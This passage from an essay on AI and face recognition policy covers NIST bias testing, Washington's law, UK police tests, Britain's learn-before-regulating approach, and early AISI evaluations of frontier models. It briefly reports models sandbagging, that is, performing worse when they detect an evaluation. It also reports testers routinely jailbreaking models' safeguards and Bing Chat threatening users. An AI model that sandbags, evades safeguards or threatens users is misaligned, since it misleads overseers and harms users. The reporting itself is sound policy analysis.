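The algorithms also differed widely. False negative rates ran from below 0.5 per cent to above 10 per cent, and a few developers, including the French company Idemia, supplied one-to-many algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives. The team refused to publish averages across algorithms because an agency normally uses only one. It advised each agency to find out how its own algorithm performed, preferably on its own images. The study did not cover surveillance video. It also set no limit for an acceptable gap, and the team noted that nobody had ever formally specified one for any use of biometrics.

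### Washington State's law of 2020

Five weeks after NIST published the study, the Washington State Senate gave a committee's version of a face recognition bill its first reading, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020). The bill passed that spring and took effect in July 2021. MRSC's *New Regulations for the Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a guide for the state's local governments, called it the first state law of its kind.

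Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.050*, a public agency that uses face recognition must require the vendor to open its service to independent tests for accuracy and "unfair performance differences across distinct subpopulations", such as groups defined by race, sex or age. If the tests reveal unfair differences, the vendor has 90 days to mitigate them, according to the Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020). Agencies must also test a system in working conditions before they use it for decisions with legal effects, such as those in criminal justice. These requirements are consistent with NIST's advice that agencies should know their own algorithm.

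Despite the apparent fit, the Washington testing clause has no link to the 2019 study, because the clause was proposed before the study. Microsoft, which is based in Washington State, proposed the same duty in December 2018, including the detail that vendors should provide a programming interface for testers. In March 2019 two US senators, Roy Blunt and Brian Schatz, put a similar clause into a federal bill that did not pass. The 90-day duty went further than Microsoft's proposal, and a link between that duty and the study is plausible. But the legislature's findings, at the head of the Act, are about civil liberties and missing persons and do not mention error rates.

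The law also gave the tests little force. It contained no apparent penalties and gave individuals no right to sue over a breach, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained that it had no teeth, according to Knobbe Martens' *Washington State's Facial Recognition Law*. The legislature also set no numerical threshold for "unfair", so a vendor and a tester could agree on a measurement and still disagree about whether the law required a remedy. A separate privacy bill, which failed, would have imposed the testing duty on vendors to private companies, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation, according to *Recapping Washington State's Privacy and Facial Recognition Bills* (2020).

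### Congress and the cities

A NIST official presented the study to a House of Representatives committee in January 2020. That June, Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and their allies in the House proposed a bill to stop federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress authorised it. Supporters of the bill cited NIST's error rates, but Congress did not pass it, so there is no enacted provision to grade.

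The first city bans came too early for the study to have influenced them. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition, and Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed before the end of October. Boston and Portland, Oregon, acted in 2020, when the study was available. It is at best plausible that the study influenced these two cities, since both could copy the earlier bans and both acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

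Many supporters of these bans also objected to mass surveillance itself. Error-free software would have worried them more, because it would track people better.

### British police and the National Physical Laboratory

In Britain, a legal duty led to the tests. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its face recognition software was biased. A year later the Metropolitan Police got government funding for a test, and the two forces hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute.

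The laboratory recruited about 400 volunteers, mostly through acting agencies, and mixed them into the crowds at five live police operations in London and Cardiff. It then replayed the video against a watchlist that included the volunteers. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that, with a watchlist of 10,000 faces and the software's default threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers on the list and produced a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 people who were not on it.

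Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.58 and below, significantly more Black volunteers than white or Asian ones had false positives, so he recommended a threshold of at least 0.6. But only seven volunteers had any false positive at 0.6, so the test could have detected only a very large difference between groups at that threshold.

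South Wales Police nonetheless used the study to help justify resuming live face recognition, ID Tech Wire reported. The study's good result made the technology easier to deploy without any new law.

The laboratory's next test went less well for the police. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody, and forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The Home Office commissioned this test of the database's algorithm, from the company Cognitec. The testers reused the 2022 volunteers' photographs, along with about 180,000 custody images.

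When the right person was in the database and the testers applied no threshold, the algorithm ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The problems arose in searches for people who were not in the database, which should have returned nobody. The table, from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), gives the percentage of those searches that returned at least one wrong person. The last row gives the percentage of searches for people in the database that found the right person.

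| Person searched for | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6 | 0.04 | 0.0 |
| Asian | 43.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Black | 51.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| White men | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Black women | 71.6 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Everyone: right person found | 99.8 | 99.0 | 91.9 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, though the white figure comes from so few errors that the exact ratio is unreliable. At 0.9 there were no false positives for any group, but the algorithm missed about 8 per cent of the people it should have found. The Home Office did not name the police's setting in its summary, but it said the algorithm found the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches at that setting, which fits a threshold of about 0.8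 or lower.

A false positive harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the search photograph. Officers must check every candidate by eye and look for other evidence, but the laboratory did not test how well they do this. The laboratory calculated that the mix of people the police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

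The Home Office had the first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's statement to Parliament recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). It published them 21 months later, on 4 December 2025. In July 2025, another minister assured the House of Lords that NPL testing had shown no bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK govt considering pleas to set police facial recognition use*. That was defensible for the live system at its default threshold, but not for the police database. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only about a week before publication, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

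The police had known too, and had at one point raised the threshold to reduce the bias. They reversed the change after forces complained that they were getting fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The last row of the table shows what the forces stood to lose from a higher threshold. The police could also have replaced the software, which was several versions old. Cognitec said in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that later versions had much less bias.

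The Home Office bought a different algorithm and said the findings were the reason, which makes this a clear case of a test changing a product. But in November 2026, about three years after the first results, it was still promising police forces the new algorithm "from next year".

### What became of the British consultation

On the day it published the database findings, the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for police face recognition. *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposed a new oversight body and testing rules to guard against bias. In January 2026 the Green peer Jenny Jones cited the algorithm's flaws in the Lords as a reason to regulate. She argued in *Crime and Policing Bill Committee Stage Day 10* (Jones, 2026) that the public could not know what the flaws had been or who had fixed them.

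The consultation closed in February. In May the government said in the King's Speech, its yearly list of planned laws, that it would legislate. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reported that by July the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, was still settling the details, and that the chair of a Lords committee had asked her why it was "all taking so long".

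On 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised that any facial recognition technology the police used would have to be independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would be able to seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. On 17 November the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner was still waiting for the Police Reform Bill to reach Parliament, and wanted to know which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in a code of practice (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). At the start of December, Britain had still not put these measures into statute.

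If the bill contains the promised testing duty, its link to the NPL findings will be graded plausible, because the findings came first and the content matches. However, ministers were also responding to the 2020 court ruling, which had already required police forces to look for bias. In the introduction to its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (Home Office, 2026), the government credited the consultation and a survey of 3,920 adults but did not mention the NPL. A committee report or a minister's speech on the clause could still raise the grade to traced.

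### Why lawmakers could use these findings

Few of these provisions can be traced to a test, but lawmakers could at least see how to use the results. One reason is that the task is always to decide whether two photographs match, and an examiner can know the right answer in advance. Tests of general-purpose models have no single task like this.

The measurement is also repeatable. The NPL follows an international standard for biometric testing and kept its 2022 photographs and video, which it reused in 2026 to test another company's live system (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). A legislature can require vendors to take such a test without knowing who will be selling the software in five years. But it must specify the threshold, because the Cognitec algorithm passes at a threshold of 0.9 and fails at 0.8.

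The errors also affect people whom discrimination law already protects. Police in Detroit held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Under existing law, federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, citing higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

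### One study, two conclusions

Because anybody could quote the NIST study's figures, both sides of the debate over face recognition could use them. Critics cited the gap of up to 100 times between groups' error rates, while the software industry cited the absolute rates. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents vendors, counted only four algorithms out of 116 with a false match rate above 1 per cent for any group. It also cited *The Critics Were Wrong*, a January 2020 paper in which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist.

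Both readings can be true. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of white faces in a million and one pair of Black faces in 10,000, the second rate is 100 times the first, but both are far below 1 per cent. An error rate of one in 10,000 hardly matters for unlocking a phone. But a police search compares a face with every photograph in the database. At that rate, a search of a million photographs would produce about 100 false matches, unless the developer had designed the algorithm to prevent this, as some had.

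The two sides also wanted different laws. Someone who reads the study as proof that the technology is biased can ask for a ban, while someone who reads it as proof that good algorithms exist can ask for a rule that agencies buy only those. NIST's measurements support the second conclusion somewhat better, because they show that vendors can shrink the gap. The measurements cannot settle whether the police should scan crowds at all, which the first cities had already decided before the study came out.

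## 2023: The case for learning first and regulating later

In 2023 nobody had a set of correct answers for testing general-purpose AI models, as testers have for face recognition. The British government gave this lack of knowledge as a reason to test the models before regulating them. The general argument is that government should study a technology first and make binding rules only once it understands the risks.

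### How the British government made the case

The UK government's policy of not legislating came before its testing of AI models. In March 2023, its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including safety, fairness and accountability, but left them without statutory force. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that "rushing to legislate too early" could put undue burdens on businesses. The government planned to use the framework to gather evidence and adjust its approach as it learned.

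The white paper dealt separately with foundation models, the large models that developers train on vast amounts of data and others adapt to many tasks. Researchers had not agreed on how these models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do, so the UK government called specific regulation "premature". But in the same passage it raised the possibility of a legal duty to report models above a certain size, measured by the computing used to train them, which is easier to monitor than data or talent.

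Seven months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), made testing central to the policy in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He complained that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies building it, and said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But he declined to rush to regulate, for two reasons. The first was a presumption in favour of innovation, which he held as a matter of principle. He introduced the second with "in any case", asking how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Instead, the state would build the ability to test models, and he announced the founding of AISI.

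The order of those reasons matters because a government with a presumption against regulation has a motive to wait even after its testers have told it everything they can. Its claim to know too little may still be sincere and correct, but it fits Carol Weiss's tactical model of research use as well as it fits an honest plan to learn.

The UK government set out the plan in AISI's founding paper, a week after the speech. It wrote that governments could develop effective rules only if they first understood the technology better. AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise", and it was to share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public.

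### What it would take to legislate

In February 2024 the government replied to comments on the white paper in a second document of the same name, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It described its first challenge as "one of knowledge" and gave AISI the task of closing the gap. It also conceded that every country would eventually need legislation, "once understanding of risk has matured". Before introducing binding measures, ministers would have to conclude that:

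- existing measures against the risks were no longer adequate;
- they had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
- they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- binding measures would reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

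AISI's model tests could help with only some of these conditions, so even a steady run of alarming results would not have satisfied them all. If testers get past a model's safeguards in an afternoon, that is evidence that existing measures are inadequate, and if they do it again a year after the company promised improvements, that suggests voluntary measures are failing. But finding a remedy takes a different kind of research, and it takes lawyers to determine how far existing powers reach and economists to assess the effect on competition.

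The government did see one direct use for test results in a future law. It suggested deciding which developers to regulate by combining tests for dangerous capabilities with a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The thresholds would change as the technology developed. But the government set no date for drafting the law and no level of danger that would prompt it to start.

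The sharpest early criticism of that omission came in *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, by Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It called the conditions "extremely broadly defined" and said they gave the government no clear target. Jess Whittlestone was then advising the technology ministry one day a week, and all three supported the targeted approach and welcomed the promise of eventual legislation. But they argued that information about AI would always be incomplete and that no perfect moment to act would arrive. They wanted a roadmap with deadlines and an explanation of what would count as a good enough answer to the government's open questions. In the meantime, they wanted laws requiring companies to report large training runs and give AISI access to their models.

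A minister could answer that nobody can specify how much understanding is enough before knowing what there is to understand. That was a fair defence of vagueness in early 2024, but it gets weaker with every year of testing.

### The five premises

Laid out in full, the argument depends on five claims:

1. Government knows too little to write good rules.
2. State testing supplies the missing knowledge.
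3. The knowledge reaches lawmakers in a form they can use.
4. Lawmakers act on it.
5. Waiting costs less than a premature rule would.

The claim about ignorance got most of the attention in 2023. The other claims matter as much, because a government that learns a great deal and then does nothing has borne the downsides of delay and still has no rule.

### Does government know too little?

On the day of Sunak's speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected the claim that we do not understand AI. He wrote in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023) that it was "overly bleak" and ignored years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. He was plainly right about some harms. NIST had measured the unequal error rates of face recognition four years earlier, and a legislature could have acted on them without a new institute.

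For frontier models, however, the ignorance was real, and the possible damage was worst. More than a year after the speech, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review by 96 experts that governments had commissioned, described specialists who looked at the same evidence and disagreed about when large-scale harm might come. Some put it decades away, others within a few years. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the review and oversaw a second edition a year later. That edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reported that developers still could not always predict what behaviour would emerge when they trained a new model.

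Government may still have known enough to write some rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a duty to print nutrition facts is process. Lawmakers need to know that an ingredient is harmful before they ban it, but they can require a label before they know whether anything in the food is harmful, and the label may help someone find out.

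Limited evidence can therefore be a good reason to postpone a ban on a kind of model. But Casper and colleagues argue that it is a reason to go ahead with requiring companies to register large models or report accidents. If lawmakers set the compute threshold for such a requirement in the wrong place, some companies fill in unnecessary forms.

One objection is the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding things on the paper's list. That answer covers only the largest companies, though a sensible threshold would exempt most of the others. Another objection is that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. They may, but if they do, it will be because the reports persuaded somebody that stricter laws were needed, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

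The first premise thus holds for only some rules. The British government had itself noticed one of the exceptions, a reporting duty that it suggested in March 2023, but postponed it along with everything else.

### What testing can supply

Sunak had a good argument for having governments, rather than companies, test AI models. A company needs knowledge that governments keep secret to judge how much its model would help someone build a chemical weapon. A government laboratory also has no product to sell. Neither point shows that testing gives lawmakers the information they need, and there are two different reasons to doubt that it does.

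Models may behave differently in use than in tests, which Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that wouldn't help with a real task. In experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, and models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. Other failures are outside what the tests measure. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable models.

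The UK government had allowed for some of this when it founded AISI. Imperfect tests are still much better than none, and the government made developing better testing methods one of the institute's research aims.

The other reason is harder to fix with better tests, because some of the evidence is not in the model. The developer knows what training data it used, what went wrong during training and what users have complained about since. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a search assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft patched the product but never published an explanation of the cause. An outside tester could have reproduced the threats but could not have found out what decisions led to them.

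Without a legal duty, a company also has a reason not to write such things down. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may be writing evidence for an opposing lawyer. Companies have lost cases over internal documents that showed they knew of a danger. A state that waits for evidence before it requires disclosure may be waiting for documents that nobody will write. This is the most damaging objection to the learn-then-regulate argument, because some of the learning can only come after a law.

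Casper and colleagues listed fifteen goals for policies that produce evidence, to show how much room there was for such laws. The goals include model registration, incident reporting, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they counted the EU as meeting nine in full and five in part, and Britain as meeting one, by having an institute. Counting goals is a crude measure, since it gives a label on AI-generated pictures the same weight as an outside risk assessment. Still, it is odd that Britain, which had argued hardest for learning first, had so few legal means of gathering evidence.

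This position has wider support than one might expect. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors argued that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised that article for proposing vague milestones and for not disclosing the business interests of five of its authors. But in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (July 2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote that policy must help to generate evidence as well as follow it. They treated disagreement among experts as a reason for policymakers to speed up research. The two groups end up close together at least on requiring disclosure, and both can support a law whose first purpose is to gather evidence.

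### Getting the knowledge to lawmakers

If testers find something important, the result still has to reach the people who draft laws. The 2001 cladding test result reached the right department but was of no use to anyone. AISI was better placed than the fire scientists because it sat inside the ministry responsible for AI policy, and the government promised to pass its findings to a central team that tracked AI risks.

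A member of Parliament cannot tell whether one alarming result outweighs three reassuring ones. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy* argues for standing mechanisms that synthesise credible evidence. What counts as credible is unsettled, however. *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Beckwith's (2025) summary of the article by Bommasani and colleagues, notes that the standard varies from one area of AI policy to another.

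Sunak had proposed one such mechanism in his speech, an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. It became the *International AI Safety Report*, with a secretariat at AISI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted its account of how hard it is to act on thin evidence. The scientific review therefore reached a state's policy advisers, but they quoted a careful description of uncertainty rather than any particular test result.

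Major legislation also takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so a committee may end up debating a model that its developer has already withdrawn. Rules can become outdated too. A compute threshold counts only the computation used in training, but developers have learned to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it responds.

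Some findings stay useful longer than others, though. A finding that one model's safeguards failed may be out of date within months, but a legislature can use a finding that testers got past the safeguards of every model they tested over two years. Only a body that keeps testing can supply that kind of evidence.

### Will lawmakers act?

Bommasani and colleagues call it "far from inevitable" that evidence will inform policy, though it may seem self-evident that it should. Weiss found much the same for social research in the 1970s. AI adds a difficulty that more testing cannot remove.

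A test might show that a new model raises a novice's chance of making a certain toxin from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, but it cannot settle whether that is too much, because that depends on how much risk people will accept in exchange for what the model does for them. The first, interim version of Bengio's review, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), left it to policymakers to choose how to balance the opportunities and the risks, and how cautious to be where a risk remained ambiguous. Proposition 65 works because California's regulations include a choice of this kind, one extra cancer per 100,000 people, which toxicologists could not have derived from studies of rats.

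The UK government had made part of the choice in its white paper, where it wrote that a pro-innovation approach means "tolerating a certain degree of risk", but it did not specify the degree. Two ministers could therefore both understand the same AISI report and still reach opposite decisions, and a government that waits until "understanding of risk has matured" to legislate could wait forever. A defender of waiting can reply that arguments about values are often partly about facts, and that good measurements reduce the disagreement over facts. That is true, but someone still has to set an acceptable level of risk, and could do so before the results come in.

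Some people who ask for more evidence may also not want any to be sufficient. Casper and colleagues present three quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess where each came from. One is from a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. Another is from the physicist Fred Singer, who in 1990 called climate science too uncertain for drastic action. The third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill.

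The resemblance is limited evidence of stalling, because people also ask for more evidence in good faith, and sometimes the evidence really is thin. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who wants evidence-based policy as a single camp. A more useful way to tell honest caution from stalling is to ask what finding would end the wait. Someone who is waiting to learn should be able to describe one, at least roughly. The British conditions of 2024 include no such finding.

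### What delay costs

The UK government warned that a law passed too soon might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. These concerns are reasonable, and bad laws also last. For example, Congress took 38 years to remove pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause.

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, is a classic statement of the fear on the other side. It argues that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can foresee then which changes it will need. In one of its examples, a royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the need for change is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

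According to Collingridge's dilemma, people who regulate early will target the wrong problems, and people who wait will learn what they need to know only when it has become hard to act on. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be mistaken, and he did not recommend either course. A reporting duty is easier to reverse than a ban or the growth of an industry.

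Bengio's reviews contain a newer version, the "evidence dilemma". As he described it in January 2025, measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared. In Collingridge's account, the harm from delay builds up gradually as a technology becomes entrenched. Bengio adds that it can also come all at once, if AI makes a sudden leap and mitigation becomes impossible. A government that waits for evidence to build up steadily would then have no time to use it.

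Bengio also saw a partial solution. Companies and governments were developing early warning systems and frameworks in which new evidence of a risk would trigger a specific response. Others would require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. In both designs, people make the difficult choice before the finding exists, as Congress did with carcinogens in 1958.

Delay also causes more ordinary problems, even if there is never a disaster. Whittlestone and colleagues pointed out that other jurisdictions would set the terms of regulation while Britain waited, and that businesses would suffer from not knowing what rules to expect. They also thought that binding measures would probably take several years to establish even if the government began at once. The total wait is therefore the time needed to understand the risk plus the time needed to legislate. Britain's later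 plans for an AI bill would show how long legislating can take.

### The American learning period

In the United States, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a version of this argument in 2024. He proposed that Congress declare a "learning period" for AI, like the one for private spaceflight, and hold back new regulation while it lasted. His proposal did not centre on a testing programme.

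A version of the idea came close to becoming law the next year. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. The Senate's version tied federal broadband money to compliance with this moratorium. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year compromise, which Blackburn abandoned. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

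As a way of learning, the clause had an obvious gap. It would have stopped the states from enforcing their laws without requiring anyone to study anything, and it named no finding that would end the pause early or justify extending it. Congress had left much the same gap in the spaceflight law, while the British version at least included an institute.

Supporters could reasonably answer that most learning about a technology comes from using it, and that developers cannot easily experiment under fifty sets of rules. But states can experiment too. If Colorado requires something of AI developers and Texas does not, researchers can compare the results to learn how the rule works, which a moratorium would prevent.

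The lopsided vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of learning first. Blackburn said she worried that the moratorium would override state protections for children and artists, including a Tennessee law against imitating musicians' voices, before Congress had replaced them. After the compromise collapsed, even Cruz voted to delete the clause. Senators refused to remove the states' rules with no federal rules to replace them, and a senator could refuse that and still think Congress knows too little to write good ones.

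### A worked example

The premises interact, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a government faces a danger from AI and can regulate now at a total loss of 40 units, counting compliance, lost innovation and whatever harm a clumsy early rule fails to prevent.

Alternatively, it can wait and test. Harm during the delay adds a loss of 20. If lawmakers then act on the findings, they write a better rule, and the remaining loss is only 10. If they do not act, the danger goes unchecked and the further loss is 80. The total loss from waiting is therefore 30 if lawmakers act and 100 if they don't.

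Let *q* be the chance that lawmakers act on the findings. The expected cost of waiting is

20 + 10*q* + 80(1 − *q*) = 100 − 70*q*.

This is less than 40 only if *q* is greater than 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Although better knowledge makes the eventual rule much cheaper than the early one, waiting is still the worse choice unless the knowledge is very likely to lead to a rule.

Waiting looks sensible with other numbers. If the delay costs only 2 and unchecked danger costs 45, the expected cost of waiting is 47 − 35*q*, which is lower than the cost of regulating now when *q* is greater than 1/5. The table keeps the cost of regulating now at 40 and the cost after a well-informed rule at 10, and varies the other two costs.

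| Cost of the delay | Cost if lawmakers never act | Waiting wins if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 6/7 (86%) |
| 20 | 45 | 5/7 (71%) |
| 2 | 80 | 3/5 (60%) |
| 2 | 45 | 1/5 (20%) |

The highest of these thresholds, 86 per cent, is harder to meet than it may look. For lawmakers to act on a finding, testers have to detect the danger, the result has to reach lawmakers in usable form, and lawmakers have to decide to legislate. If each step independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all three succeed only 73 per cent of the time. To reach 86 per cent, each step would need to succeed about 95 per cent of the time.

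The example understates the case for waiting by assuming that the danger is real. Tests may show that it isn't, in which case the government avoids a pointless rule. Suppose the chance that the danger is real is only 50%, and the costs of 10 and 80 arise only if it is. The expected cost of waiting in the first example then falls to 60 − 35*q*, and the threshold drops from 6/7 to 4/7. The case for testing before legislating grows stronger as the danger becomes less likely.

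The example is also unfair to the critics because it omits Casper and colleagues' recommendation to pass a low-cost disclosure law now and decide on stricter rules later. With the original numbers, each ten-percentage-point increase in *q* saves 7. A reporting duty that cost 5 and raised *q* by that much would save more than it cost, even before counting any harm the reports helped prevent.

Waiting to regulate makes sense if delay does little harm and governments usually act on what they learn, but not if both assumptions are wrong. People can disagree about these assumptions even if they agree entirely about how little anyone understood in 2023. The effects of delay depend partly on harms that have not happened and may never happen. The record can help show how often findings lead to rules, and AISI began adding to that record in 2024.

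## 2024 to 2025: What the first government evaluations of frontier models found

AISI published its first test results in May 2024, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul. Over the next nineteen months it tested two models jointly with its American counterpart and summarised two years of work in a report on trends. The models it tested are now far behind the frontier. OpenAI's o1, one of the two tested jointly, ranked first of 86 models on an index of general ability at its release but has since dropped to 124th of 248, according to *o1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The results still matter as the earliest public evidence of what governments could learn by testing.

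### Five models without names

According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, AISI ran the first tests in April 2024 on five language models that the public could already use. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) identifies the models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

For the cyber tests, AISI took capture-the-flag puzzles from student competitions, 83 for high-school students and 12 for university students, and gave each model three attempts at each. The best models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles. They could sometimes reverse engineer a file in the university puzzles but made no other progress. Because public puzzles may have been in the models' training data, AISI also wrote ten of its own. The models did about as well on those, so they were probably not just repeating memorized answers.

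In chemistry and biology, AISI put more than 600 unpublished questions to the models and to human experts, who could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. AISI's automatic marker hardly ever passed an answer that human markers had failed, but its marks often differed from theirs on which answers were partly correct.

AISI also tested some of the models as agents on software tasks. Purple and Blue completed between 20 and 40 per cent of the tasks that would take a human engineer less than an hour. They completed none of the long tasks, which could take a person more than four hours.

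AISI tested the safeguards of four of the models by asking them harmful questions. When it asked directly, most of the models usually refused, although one, Green, answered up to 28 per cent of one set. When AISI used basic jailbreaks, all four complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The jailbreaks barely reduced the models' accuracy on similar but harmless questions, which suggests that the harmful answers were often correct too.

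AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

### Two tests before release

In late 2024 AISI and CAISI, then still called the US AI Safety Institute, tested two models before their release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. This time the institutes named the models. They told the developers the results before release, but US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out four weeks after the model, and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out nearly two weeks after o1.

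The table gives the main scores in per cent. Each comparison score is the best result among a few models that were already public.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Comparison | o1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| AISI: apprentice-level cyber challenges | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| CAISI: improving a machine-learning model | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
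| AISI: software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| AISI: general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. The Claude test included only 14 of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, which were meant for someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, so a score of 36 per cent means five tasks and 29 per cent means four (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A month later the set had 13 tasks, and the upgraded Claude solved six of them, or 46 per cent, according to the technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). If a law had barred the release of any model that scored above 40 per cent, Claude would have passed in November and failed in December, with little or no change to the model.

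The institutes also got opposite results for o1. CAISI found it the best of the models at hacking challenges, because it solved every challenge the others solved, plus three cryptography problems. AISI found that it did slightly worse than Claude. Neither was necessarily wrong, because they used different challenges and the gaps were within or close to the margins of error. But a lawmaker who read only one set of results would have misjudged how certain the ranking was.

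CAISI got past Claude's safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks. AISI added some of its own and could routinely get past them. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other models. The o1 test did not cover safeguards.

CAISI gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, and Claude scored well below human experts in most areas. With access to specialist software, however, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI ran its own biology tests on both models but did not publish the results.

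The institutes warned that the results did not indicate whether either model was "safe or appropriate for release". The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, nevertheless wrote in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the Claude results raised "alarming questions" about the state of AI safety.

### Two years of results

In December 2025, UK AISI combined its results for more than 30 systems in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report does not name the systems or their developers because AISI wanted to show trends rather than compare companies.

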